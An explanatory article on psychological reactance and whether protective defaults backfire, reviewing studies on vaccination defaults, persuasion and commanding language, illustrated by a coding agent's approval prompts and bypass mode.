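# Psychological reactance and backfire against protective defaults

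## What reactance is and why a protective default might provoke it

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened or lost. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, and health researchers now commonly use it to explain why some campaigns push people toward the behavior they were meant to discourage. A protective default, which is a setting that guards people from harm unless they change it, could backfire in the same way. People who find the setting restrictive or condescending may switch it off and lose protection they would otherwise have kept.

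For example, a team building a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf, must decide whether the agent asks before it acts. If it asks, a developer can catch a command that would delete the wrong directory. But the team fears that developers will resent being asked, turn the prompts off, and end up with no checks at all.

The agent asks through an approval prompt, a request that the user allow one action before the agent takes it. The prompt typically shows the command or file change. Many coding agents also have a bypass mode, a setting in which the agent acts without approval checks. A developer may never look at the setting that controls approval, but the prompts it produces are hard to miss and can appear many times in one session.

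### Defaults, opt-outs and active choice

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. For example, in *Default clinic appointments promote influenza vaccination uptake without a displacement effect* (2016), Chapman, Li and colleagues randomly assigned 886 patients of a New Jersey medical practice to three groups. The first group got a letter with a flu-shot appointment already booked, which they could cancel or move. The second got a letter inviting them to book one, and the third got no letter. In the first group, 16% got a shot at the practice's flu clinic, compared with 5% in the second and 2% in the third. Including shots given at ordinary doctor's visits, the totals were 27%, 18% and 17%.

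An opt-out is a deliberate move away from the default, whatever the reason, so a high opt-out rate does not by itself show reactance. Of the 295 patients given a ready-made appointment for a flu shot, 131 (44%) cancelled it, but 17 of those 131 got the shot at the practice anyway, and the group as a whole ended up better protected than the other two. Of the patients who did not cancel, 71% missed the appointment, which is expensive for the clinic but is little evidence of defiance.

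Active choice removes the default, so the person has to pick an option. *Enhanced active choice* (Keller, Harlam and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a form for a hypothetical flu-shot program. One version had a single box to tick for "I will get a flu shot", and leaving it blank meant no. Another had two boxes, yes and no, and people had to tick one. On the two-box form 62% of employees said yes, compared with 42% on the one-box form. These percentages are rough, because only 55 people took part across three versions of the form.

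The team can also use active choice as a baseline for judging whether its fear is justified. A default backfires when fewer people end up with the protected option than would under active choice or the opposite default. A large number of opt-outs alone does not prove that this has happened, as the flu clinic's 44% shows.

### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults influence choices. The first is endorsement, in which people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The second is ease, since keeping the default avoids both the paperwork of switching and the effort of deciding. The third is endowment, in which people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

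Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested several explanations for why defaults influence choices. They asked 190 adults to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with one type of light bulb and offered to swap it at no extra cost. When the contractor had fitted incandescent bulbs, 44% chose incandescent; when the contractor had fitted efficient fluorescent ones, 20% did. Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts. They listed more points in favor of the bulb already in place, and listed them earlier, which statistically accounted for the effect of the default. Participants' own ratings of how far they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes, or had taken the easier path, did not predict their choices. This supports endowment as the explanation, although people may not be good judges of whether a contractor's hint swayed them.

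A broader comparison found more support for the role of endorsement. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) had two trained raters score how strongly the design of each of 58 default datasets would activate each channel. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. The researchers urge caution about the result for ease because the raters could judge only from the study designs and few experiments vary how hard it is to leave the default. Governments do vary this difficulty; Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

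A default might provoke reactance because people can read it as an endorsement. A developer who reads "ask before acting" as advice infers that someone wants them to keep that setting. They may welcome the advice from a vendor they trust. But the inference that makes the default persuasive could also make it feel like pressure.

### Brehm's theory, step by step

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) lays out the theory in four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens it, the threat arouses reactance, and the person tries to get the freedom back.

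Reactance requires a freedom that the person knows about and feels able to use. *New Directions in Reactance Research* explains that people see themselves as having specific freedoms, not as being free in every situation. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, concludes that restricting a freedom nobody perceives will arouse no reactance. By this logic, a developer who has worked for months with an agent that never asks has a freedom to lose, while a newcomer whose first agent asks from the start may not.

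A threat to a freedom is anything that makes it harder to exercise. Bans remove a freedom outright, but advice and persuasion also count as threats, and so can a favor that comes with pressure to return it. People whose freedom is threatened feel reactance, an unpleasant state of arousal that drives them to restore the freedom they have lost or stand to lose.

People can respond to a threatened freedom in several ways. The most direct is to do what is forbidden or refuse what they are urged to do, which researchers call a boomerang effect. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes others: people come to value the restricted option more and the imposed one less, they criticize the source of the threat, or they watch someone else do what they cannot. A reactant developer might switch on bypass mode. Or they might leave the prompts on, conclude that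 the vendor is incompetent, and show a colleague how to turn the prompts off. Only the switch to bypass mode would appear in the developer's own settings.

An early experiment shows how little it can take to provoke reactance. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, told each student in a pair at Duke University that both would write short essays on the same side of an issue, and that the other student would choose the side. Each student then received a note, supposedly from the other student but written by the experimenters. In the control group it read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you" (or "disagree"). In two other groups it began "I've decided we will both agree". The note always named the side that the student already favored.

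The students rated their opinion on a 31-point scale before and after the note. Those who got the polite note moved 1.4 points further toward their original side. Those who got the curt note and expected five such decisions moved 4.2 points away from it. Students who got the same curt note but expected to choose for themselves on the other four essays barely moved, and did not differ reliably from the control group. All three groups found the supposed sender about equally likable and competent, so dislike of the sender is a poor explanation for the results.

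People in this experiment backed away from a position they already held, which is a concern for protective defaults. In principle, a developer who would have chosen approval prompts anyway could come to like them less after being told to use them. Still, this was one experiment that measured opinions, not behavior, and the 90 students in the analysis were all women. The effect of expecting further orders is also uncertain, because an earlier study by the same two researchers had failed to find it, and Rosenberg and colleagues describe the later evidence on threats to several freedoms as sparse. Sensenig and Brehm thought that reactance more often weakens an attempt at influence than reverses it.

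### What should make reactance stronger

According to the theory, reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. A developer who cares little about running an agent unattended should therefore feel little reactance to a prompt. Wording affects the size of the threat. Communication researchers compare messages that use "must" or "should", which they call freedom-threatening language, with messages that use "perhaps" or "maybe". The threat is also larger when the intent to persuade is obvious or the source has power over the person.

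Reactance also depends on whether people think they can recover the freedom. Those who see no way to do so eventually stop trying. Steindl and colleagues report work by Kristin Laurin and others which found that people rationalized a restriction that was certain to take effect but reacted against one that might still fall through. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) describe a more general version from Brehm's later work on motivation. In that account, the effort people put into a goal depends on how much it matters and how hard it is to reach, and effort is low at both extremes of difficulty. Reactance should therefore be weakest when recovering the freedom is very easy or impossible, and strongest somewhere in between.

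### Measuring it

Brehm did not think anyone could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, which made it tempting to blame reactance whenever a message failed. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen introduced a direct measure of state reactance, the reactance a person feels in one situation.

Dillard and Shen measure reactance in two ways. People rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, each from 0 to 4. They also write down whatever they thought while reading it, and coders discard statements of feeling and irrelevant remarks, then count the remaining negative thoughts. Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: negative thought alone, anger alone, the two as separate processes, or a blend of the two whose effects can't be separated. The blend fitted best in two experiments, on flossing and on student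 drinking. Stephen Rains found the same in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies and 4,942 people.

Many researchers now replace the written thoughts with short ratings. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, averaged the anger ratings with people's ratings of whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavorable, negative or bad. Short ratings are far more practical for a software team than training people to code written thoughts, though Reynolds-Tylus notes that nobody has systematically checked whether they are as valid.

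Anger and negative thoughts alone don't show reactance, because they can have other causes. Reynolds-Tylus points out that bad grammar or an ugly font can annoy a reader, and a slow or badly placed prompt can likewise annoy a developer. Researchers therefore first measure whether people perceived a threat to their freedom, then check that this perception led to the anger. Dillard and Shen measure perceived threat with four items, which cover whether the message threatened the person's freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them, tried to manipulate them, or tried to pressure them. A survey of irritated users cannot identify reactance without these items.

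Researchers have also measured reactance through heart rate. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined being unable to visit a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rate rose immediately if the restriction seemed illegitimate, and later if they were given reasons for it. Some doubt remains about what all these measures capture. Schumpe and Leander observe that anger and counterarguments are emotions and thoughts, whereas the theory is about a motivation, which remains largely an assumption.

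Trait reactance, unlike state reactance, is a person's general tendency to feel reactance across situations. Researchers most often measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which asks people how much they agree with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" (reproduced in *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*). They still disagree about how many distinct things the scale measures, and some critics suspect that trait scales may measure only emotion. Trait and state reactance can interact. In a 2024 study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, a message that presented COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more state reactance than one that presented it as voluntary, but only among people high in trait reactance.

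### Why a default is a puzzling case

A default leaves every option open. The flu-clinic patients could cancel, and a developer can change the setting. Keller and colleagues count this among the advantages of opt-out policies, which are non-coercive and let people who know they want something different make the effort to get it. There seems, then, to be no lost freedom to restore. An opt-out that takes one click is also at the very easy end of the range that Schumpe and Leander describe, where reactance should be weak.

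The theory predicts reactance to a default only if people perceive pressure in it. They might perceive it in the wording, in a sense that the vendor is steering them, or in an awkward opt-out process. A team that buries the off switch three menus deep to keep more people protected makes opting out harder, bringing it closer to the moderate difficulty at which the theory predicts the strongest resistance.

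Approval prompts complicate this further because they leave the decision to the user. "Tried to make a decision for me" poorly describes a question that the user can answer either way. A developer who thinks of freedom as control over what runs on their machine may feel that the prompt protects it, while one who thinks of it as being able to start a task and walk away will feel that the prompt is an obstacle. Brehm's theory does not settle which developer is typical. It gives the clearest reason to expect reactance when a team adds prompts in an update for people who are used to working without them, and then makes it slow to restore the old behavior.

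## How to tell reactance from other reasons for opting out

Suppose a team adds approval prompts to its coding agent in an update, and 40% of developers turn them off within a month. As with the flu clinic's cancelled appointments, the team can't tell from the number alone whether this is a backlash.

### When a high opt-out rate is not backfire

In a hypothetical trial, a vendor randomly assigns new users to three versions of its agent. In the permissive version, the agent acts without asking permission unless the user turns prompts on, and 8% do. In the active-choice version, users must choose "prompts" or "no prompts" before they start, and 30% choose prompts. In the protective version, prompts are on by default, and 60% of users keep them.

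Although 40% of users opted out of the protective default, 60% still had prompts, compared with 30% under active choice and 8% under the permissive default. That is twice the share under active choice, and the protective default would have backfired by that comparison only if fewer than 30% had kept the prompts.

The 40% opt-out rate in the protective version is also weak evidence of annoyance. Under active choice, with no default steering them, 70% of users declined the prompts, so preference alone could explain every opt-out in the protective version.

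Whether a protective default looks successful depends on the baseline. If only 25% had kept the prompts, the default would still have protected three times as many people as the permissive one, but fewer than if the vendor had asked people to choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues define a default effect as the difference between an opt-out and an opt-in arrangement, and their meta-analysis excludes comparisons with forced choice, so a team can't learn from the average effect whether its default works better than forced choice.

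A default can increase the total number of users who are protected and still provoke reactance in a minority. Of the 300 users per 1,000 who would have picked prompts, perhaps 50 turned them off in irritation and 250 kept them, while 350 of the other 700 never got round to changing the setting. That gives the same total of 600. A team should worry most about the 50, because they wanted the protection and gave it up.

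### Five causes and what each predicts

Different reasons for opting out call for different remedies. If developers opt out because the prompts are slow, politer wording will not bring them back. The predictions below follow from the logic of each explanation, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Cause | When people opt out | Who opts out | Effect of softer wording | Effect of fewer prompts |
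|---|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer the other option | Soon after they find the setting, or when they start work that carries little risk | People with grounds to expect little harm, often the better informed | None from tone, though new facts may change minds | Small |
| The default costs time | During long or urgent tasks | People who get the most prompts | None | Large |
| Repeated prompts have worn out their attention | Late, after many rapid approvals, or never | People who have approved many harmless actions | Brief, and any visible change would do as well | Large, and people read the remaining prompts more carefully |
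| They distrust the setter | When the default seems to serve the vendor, or after the vendor loses their trust | People with a low opinion of the vendor | Small, though a credible reason or a trusted source helps | Small |
| They feel a freedom is threatened | At once, sometimes before they have seen a prompt | People used to the old freedom or high in trait reactance, including some who would have chosen prompts | Large | Small while the wording still commands |

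### Preference, time and worn-out attention

Some people opt out because the default is wrong for them. *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009) gives the example of air bags, which are standard in new American cars. Air bags save lives overall, but they have endangered small-framed women and children, who could have good reason to want them switched off. A developer who runs an agent inside a disposable copy of a machine, where deleting a directory does no harm, has a similarly good reason to opt out of protective prompts. The share of people who decline prompts under active choice gives a rough estimate of how common such preferences are.

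Developers who opt out to save time are not showing reactance, because they would keep the protection if it took no time. The effort of switching normally keeps people on a default, but other things do too. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in which keeping and leaving an organ-donation default took the same number of mouse clicks. Still, 82% ended up as donors when donation was the default, and 42% when it was not.

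The effort of answering approval prompts pushes people away from the default. Keeping a pension default takes no daily effort, whereas keeping the prompts takes a few seconds every time one appears. If answering a prompt takes five seconds and turning prompts off takes thirty, opting out saves time after the sixth prompt. A developer could opt out for this reason without feeling that the prompts threaten their freedom. If effort is the reason, opt-outs should rise with the number of prompts a person has answered and fall when the agent stops asking about harmless actions.

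Habituation, the loss of attention to a prompt after many repetitions, may not lead to an opt-out at all. A developer who approves everything without reading has little reason to turn the prompts off. Such developers count among the 60% who kept the prompts, but the prompts no longer protect them much. People who approve a command that deletes files as quickly as one that lists them have probably stopped reading.

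Repetition could also persuade people that the prompts are useless. *Impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* hypothesizes that people judge a default by a small sample of similar past cases, and so neglect rare events. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of it appearing at least once in five past cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. For an event that happens 10% of the time, this is 41%, so most people who think back over five cases will recall none. If one prompt in a hundred catches a harmful command, the chance is about 5%. On this hypothesis, experience makes people more likely to reject the defaults that guard against rare losses. Developers who reject prompts for this reason are still paying attention, unlike habituated developers, and one prompt that caught a real mistake might persuade them to accept the default again for a while.

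### Distrust of the setter

Some people reject a default out of distrust, because of what it suggests about the vendor's motives or competence. To an observer, this looks much like reactance, since in both cases people seem to be defying the vendor.

Marketing researchers have studied this sort of suspicion for decades. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* (2018) recommends for understanding how people respond to nudges. According to the model, people respond to an attempt at persuasion by drawing on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. Knowledge of persuasion includes beliefs about which tactics persuaders use, whether those tactics work and are fair, and how to respond to them. Wright had earlier called a consumer's intuitive theory of marketers' tactics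 a "schemer schema".

A developer could turn off approval prompts because of topic knowledge (how often agents run destructive commands), knowledge of the persuader (the vendor's record), or persuasion knowledge (that vendors choose defaults to steer people). None of these reasons requires a threat to the developer's freedom.

Brown and Krishna (2004) apply the idea to defaults in *The Skeptical Shopper*. They ask the reader to imagine buying a computer online with either a 15-inch monitor or a more expensive 19-inch one. In one version, the small monitor is the default and the shopper can pay to upgrade. In the other, the large monitor is the default and the shopper can save money by switching to the small one. The options are the same, but the second version may make a shopper wonder about the seller's motives. A shopper who concludes that the seller is trying to inflate the bill has a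 reason to choose the smaller monitor.

Explanations of default effects based on endowment or limited attention do not predict that a default could drive people away from the preselected option. Brown and Krishna's explanation does, and their two experiments supported it. The size and direction of the default effect depended on whether the choice made shoppers think about the seller's behavior and how that changed their interpretation of the default. Shoppers who became suspicious could treat the default as a reason to pick something else.

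A laboratory game shows how strong distrust can be without any provocation. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, had participants guess whether a set of nine cards had more red or black cards. Each participant had an imperfect clue, as did another player, the setter, who chose a default color that participants could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the setter's interests matched the participants' fully, partly or not at all.

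When setters' interests matched those of participants, setters chose a default that reflected their own clue 98% of the time, and participants accepted the default 90% of the time. These figures fell to 75% and 74% when interests matched partly, and to 56% and 58% when they conflicted. Someone who ignored an uninformative default would still agree with it about half the time by chance, so the 58% acceptance rate suggests that self-interested setters had lost most of their influence.

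This is reasonable under the model behind the game. A setter's payoff is μ × *U* + *b*, where *U* is the decision-maker's own payoff, μ is how much the setter cares about it, and *b* is the setter's private benefit from the choice. When μ is small, the setter picks whatever raises *b*, and the default reveals little about what is good for the decision-maker. Suppose, for illustration, that a setter's clue is right 80% of the time. With setters as truthful as those in the experiment, the default would be right about 79% of the time when interests matched and 54% when they conflicted. Someone whose own clue is right 70% of the time should follow the default when interests match and ignore it when they conflict, whether or not they feel angry.

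In the game, participants with the best clues almost always opted out when the default contradicted them, even when the setter was on their side. So if experienced developers turn prompts off more often than beginners do, they may simply be relying on their own knowledge. Distrust in the game reduced the default's influence toward zero but did not reverse it. The influence reverses only if people take the default as evidence against the option, as Brown and Krishna's shopper might with the large monitor.

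*Communicating Through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), a later version of this research, adds a representative survey in which consumers commonly saw defaults as strategic choices by the setter. So it is not unusual for a developer to wonder why a vendor wants prompts on. They might decide that the vendor wants to be able to blame the user who clicked "approve", or they might doubt the vendor's competence, for instance because the agent asks permission to list the files in a folder. Making the setting less annoying does not address either suspicion.

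Suspicion does not always weaken a default. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), found that telling people how a default was meant to influence them changed how fair they thought it was, but did not weaken its effect on their choices. They argue that people don't know how to counter the way a default directs their thoughts. I think these findings are compatible with the card game because distrust removes the implied recommendation, but people may still treat the default as something they already have. In the card game, people had little reason to keep the default besides the recommendation.

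### Social sensemaking

Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, put distrust and reactance into one framework, which they call social sensemaking. People facing a choice often try to work out why someone has presented it this way. They may then consider what their decision will convey to that person and to anyone else watching.

Krijnen and colleagues call the first stage information leakage, because people who set defaults can reveal their beliefs without intending to. Their example is a retirement plan. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi had raised savings by letting employees commit to save more in the future, but they offered this only to people who had declined to start immediately. When John Beshears and others offered employees a direct choice between starting now and starting later, total contributions fell. Employees may have inferred that their employer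 saw no urgency, and a follow-up laboratory experiment supported this explanation. A coding-agent vendor could make a similar mistake by presenting bypass mode and the prompts as equally ordinary choices, which might suggest that it considers running without checks safe.

The second stage is behavioral signaling. In one study that Krijnen and colleagues describe, people could take a test for a fictitious disease, either as a routine test they could decline or as an extra one they could request. The default made more difference when the disease spread through unprotected sex than when it spread through coughing, perhaps because requesting the test might suggest a risky past or declining it something to hide. Developers whose colleagues can see their settings may have similar concerns, and their decision to keep the prompts could depend on whether the team sees prompts as careful or timid.

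Distrust belongs mainly to the first stage because it is a judgment about the setter. Krijnen and colleagues discuss reactance under the second stage, where people who see a default as coercive show their independence by acting against the setter's apparent goal. This is somewhat narrower than Brehm's theory, in which a person can want a freedom back even when nobody is watching. If people commonly opt out only where others can see them do it, signaling is a better explanation than reactance.

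People don't always think this hard about a setting. Krijnen and colleagues list five conditions that make it more likely (PreDICT): uncertain preferences, distrust, an important decision, a noticeable change, and transparency about the attempt to influence. An update that adds prompts meets at least the change condition. Krijnen and colleagues expect the effect of change to fade as people come to see the new arrangement as normal, so a burst of opt-outs after an update may not last. Sensemaking can also lead people to keep a default. People who are unsure what they want often look for guidance, and they may take it from the default if they think well of the setter. Krijnen and colleagues therefore recommend an audit before launch, in which the setter considers whether people are likely to start interpreting the default, what they would infer about the setter, and what they would expect their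 own choice to signal.

### When a freedom feels threatened

People showing reactance object to the pressure itself, whatever they think of the option or of whoever set the default. Sensenig and Brehm's students resisted the curt note but thought no less of its sender, so their resistance was reactance rather than distrust. The card players refused defaults out of distrust, since they were free to reject every one and had no reason to feel pushed.

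Outside the laboratory, reactance and distrust often occur together. Krijnen and colleagues suspect that reactance is most likely when a decision matters personally, when people care a great deal about their freedom, and when they distrust whoever set the default. Someone who already suspects a vendor's motives will probably find a prompt pushier than someone who trusts the vendor would.

Researchers also sometimes blur the difference between reactance and distrust. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* describes people who supported a policy's goal but objected to the nudge used to reach it, and treats their concern about manipulation as reactance, though it could equally be distrust. Dillard and Shen's four items for perceived threat have the same problem, because one covers whether a message tried to manipulate the person. A developer who thinks the vendor is shifting blame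 might agree with that item and still feel free to choose. A team that uses the scale should look at the answers to each item as well as the average. High scores on the manipulation item alone suggest distrust, while high scores on the threat to free choice are better evidence of reactance.

When people opt out, and which people do, can also help identify reactance. Reactance can begin when a default is announced, before it has taken up anyone's time. It can also lead people to reject an option they had already chosen, as when some registered Dutch organ donors revoked their consent after a vote to make donation the default. Neither preference nor lost time easily explains those revocations, although distrust of the government might.

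### Working back from an opt-out to its cause

The simplest approach is to ask people why they opted out, but their answers can mislead. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* reports that Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found people judge a nudge largely by how they feel about its goal or its sponsor. When they removed the partisan cues, the partisan difference disappeared. A developer who writes "it's my machine" on a feedback form may therefore be objecting to the vendor, or to the idea of supervising an agent.

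Usage logs are a better place to start. People who opt out before seeing any prompts are not doing so because prompts have taken up their time or worn out their attention. If opt-outs rise with the number of prompts people have answered, the prompts themselves are the likely problem. A team should also check whether opt-outs cluster by employer or installation guide, because somebody else may have made the change or talked users into it. For example, a setup script that turns on bypass mode for a whole department could produce hundreds of opt-outs even if none of the developers were reactant. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) compares the defaults for retirement savings and bank overdrafts and argues that protective defaults fail to hold when firms have the motive and access to move people out of them, particularly if the decision is confusing and people are unsure what they want.

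After that, the team can vary one thing at a time. To test for reactance, it can make the wording less commanding while keeping the facts and everything else the same. "You must approve this command" and "This command deletes 40 files; you may want to check it" differ in tone, but the second also gives the reader a new reason to be careful, so any improvement could come from the tone or the added information. To test for distrust, the team can keep the wording and change who recommends the setting, perhaps from the vendor to the developer's own security team.

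The effect of cutting the number of prompts is harder to interpret. Fewer prompts save time and may restore attention, but developers who hear about the change might also see it as a concession and feel less pressured. The team will learn more if it makes the cut in a randomized trial, without announcing it, and measures perceived threat as well as opt-outs. If opt-outs fall but perceived threat doesn't change, developers were probably opting out because the prompts interrupted their work, not because of reactance.

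## How strong reactance is and how well the findings replicate

Commanding language reliably makes people modestly angrier and more critical of a message, and it probably has a smaller effect on what they decide. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with health messages. Experiments on unwanted advice and on control have produced more dramatic reversals, but the advice experiments were small, and the main result on control was weaker when other researchers repeated the experiment.

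### What commanding language does

Zixi Li and Jingyuan Shi pooled 146 effect sizes from 33 studies in *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025). They compared messages with a lot of freedom-threatening language to messages with little, and reported the results as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Relationship | Number of effect sizes | Average r |
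|---|---|---|
| Commanding wording and anger | 28 | .21 |
| Commanding wording and negative thoughts | 25 | .17 |
| Commanding wording and reactance | 53 | .20 |
| Gain or loss framing and reactance | 12 | −.02 |
| Anger and persuasion | 42 | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | 39 | −.18 |

The number of effect sizes for reactance (53) equals the 28 for anger plus the 25 for negative thoughts, so the .20 appears to combine the two rows above it rather than being a separate finding.

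An r of .21 means that in a random pair of people, one who read the commanding version and one who read the softer version, the one who read the commanding version would be angrier about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

Framing a message around what people gain by acting, rather than what they lose by not acting, made no detectable difference to how much reactance it provoked. However, this result is based on only 12 effect sizes.

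According to *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's announcement of the study, people showed more reactance to text alone than to richer formats such as video, and more when a message concerned something they do habitually. Approval prompts are mostly text and interrupt work that developers do every day, so the average effect could understate the effect of a badly worded prompt.

The correlations show that angrier people were less persuaded, but everyone could still have moved toward the recommended behavior, some less than others. The correlations therefore don't show the announcement's further claim, that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what they are asked.

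A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions. It combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total, and examined the whole sequence that the theory proposes, in which commanding language leads to perceived threat, then reactance, then weaker persuasion. The results generally fitted the theory, but they varied significantly between studies and differed with the type of sample and with participants' age and gender.

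Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, a news report on the research, writes that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak. There was a hint that reactance hurt persuasion more among men. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so a team can't assume that deleting one of three "musts" will reduce reactance by a third. Studies that measured only anger gave much the same results as studies that measured only negative thoughts, which helps a team that has room for just a few questions.

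These two meta-analyses are not fully independent, because both cover research on threatening language and health, and they probably share many studies. Both could also overestimate the effect if researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which commanding language had no effect. Because results vary so much, the average does not reliably predict the effect of any particular prompt.

### From anger to a changed decision

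A team mostly wants to know whether irritated developers will turn the prompts off. Li and Shi's averages allow a rough estimate. Commanding wording has a correlation of .21 with anger, and anger has a correlation of −.23 with persuasion. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, meaning the part of the wording's influence on persuasion that passes through anger:

.21 × −.23 ≈ −.05

This is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Suppose 60% of developers would keep their prompts if the wording were polite, as in the hypothetical trial described earlier. If this effect on persuasion carried over fully to behavior, commanding wording would reduce that share to about 56%. In that trial, only 30% chose prompts when they had to pick, so a loss of four percentage points would be far too small to count as backfire.

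The same calculation for negative thoughts gives .17 × −.18, or about −.03. Adding the two figures gives −.08, but the sum counts some of the effect twice because anger and negative thoughts overlap.

The estimate assumes that both numbers are causal effects. That is reasonable for the .21, which comes from experiments that varied the wording, but the −.23 is only a correlation. People who already dislike flossing may get angry at a message about flossing and also ignore it. If so, their dislike causes both, and the true indirect effect is closer to zero. Error in measuring anger biases the estimate in the other direction, because it tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. The calculation also assumes that the two averages apply to the same people, though they come from different sets of results.

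It also leaves out the effects of wording that don't come from reactance. Forceful wording may be clearer or more convincing, and that can outweigh the anger it causes. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* compared messages that expressed high or low certainty that alcohol causes cancer. The high-certainty messages aroused more reactance, which lowered people's belief in the link by 0.11 points. But they raised that belief by 0.54 points in other ways, so reactance offset about a fifth of the increase and left a net gain of 0.43.

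Some studies found that people react against messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, and one reported that this reactance reduced support for climate policy. Rode and colleagues (2022) note that this result does not show the message's total effect, and that the other studies of reactance did not report how the messages affected attitudes such as support for policy. A team that finds reactance to its prompts should therefore also check how many people end up protected.

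The studies that Ma and colleagues combined averaged about 300 participants each. A study of that size would usually detect a correlation of .20 between wording and anger, but it would rarely detect an overall effect of .05 on what people choose. A team would need about 3,100 users to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller effect.

### Advice that contradicts a first impression

The strongest evidence that people do the opposite of what they are told comes from experiments on unsolicited advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, showed students the taste scores and calorie counts of four granola bars. Bar C tasted better than bar B and had fewer calories, and bar A was better than bar D on both counts, so nearly everyone chose A or C. Before choosing, the students read a recommendation for or against either B or C. The recommendation came from a magazine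 called *Health and Fitness* or from a stranger who had taken part in a taste test at a mall.

Bar C was chosen by 59% of students when the stranger advised against it and by 93% when the magazine did. Fewer students, 71%, chose it when the magazine recommended it. Praise for the inferior bar B also led students to choose C, with 87% doing so.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann argue that these students did not simply distrust the magazine. If they had, they would have ignored it, as they seem to have ignored the stranger. But each group had only about 16 students, so a few different choices would have changed the percentages considerably.

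A second experiment, with 90 students, tested whether the reversal depended on having a real choice. Some students thought they might receive samples of the bar they picked, and others thought they might receive a bar selected at random. After the magazine advised against bar C, 95% of the first group chose it, compared with 44% of the second. The theory predicts this pattern because people who can't determine the outcome have little freedom to defend. The first group was also more confident of having chosen correctly, but less satisfied with the experience of choosing.

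In their last two experiments, Fitzsimons and Lehmann measured trait reactance with the Hong scale and split the students into a high and a low half.

| Product and advice | High trait reactance: chose the product | Low trait reactance: chose the product |
|---|---|---|
| Granola bar, expert recommends it | 53% | 63% |
| Granola bar, expert advises against it | 79% | 36% |
| Car, expert recommends it | 47% | 53% |
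| Car, expert advises against it | 92% | 52% |

More students in the highly reactant half chose the granola bar after the expert criticized it, and fewer in the other half did. The share of the whole sample choosing it was about 58% with or without the criticism, so a researcher looking only at the average would have concluded that the advice had no effect. With the car, the less reactant students' choices barely changed, and the advice backfired overall.

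These reversals are much larger than the meta-analyses would suggest. One reason may be that the students lost almost nothing by defying the expert, because bar C and the favored car were good choices on the information they had. By contrast, a developer who turns off approval prompts takes on some risk. The experiments also lacked a group that received no advice, so it is hard to say how much the advice changed people's choices. Fitzsimons and Lehmann inferred reactance from trait scores and from people's choices and satisfaction, without asking whether anyone felt that the advice threatened their freedom.

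The advice also came after students had compared the products. Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubt that their results apply when advice arrives before people have formed a preference, because it may then seem like one more piece of information. People often encounter the defaults in a newly installed coding agent before they have formed a preference, but by the time an update changes a default, they already know how they like to work. These experiments therefore give more reason to worry about defaults changed in updates than about those set at installation.

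### The hidden costs of control

Economists have studied the related problem that employers who check up on workers may lose their goodwill. Falk and Kosfeld (2004) tested this with a two-player game in *Distrust*, the working paper for their 2006 article "The Hidden Costs of Control". According to Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, one player, the agent, has 120 units of experimental money and decides how much to transfer to the other, the principal, who receives two units for every unit the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum transfer or leave the agent free.

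When a principal controls agents by setting a minimum transfer, selfish agents give more, but generous agents may give less. Suppose the minimum is 10 units. An agent who would have given nothing must now give 10, but an agent who would have given 30 out of goodwill may resent the minimum and give only 15. With one agent of each kind, the principal receives 25 with control and 30 without it. With two selfish agents for every generous one, the principal receives 35 with control and 30 without it.

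Falk and Kosfeld found that control made agents less motivated to give, and that most principals chose not to impose it. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as both a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice. They felt distrusted, unlike the suspicious shopper, who distrusts the seller. A developer could likewise take an approval prompt as a hint that the vendor thinks them careless, although it would be more natural to read it as a sign that the vendor has doubts about the AI agent.

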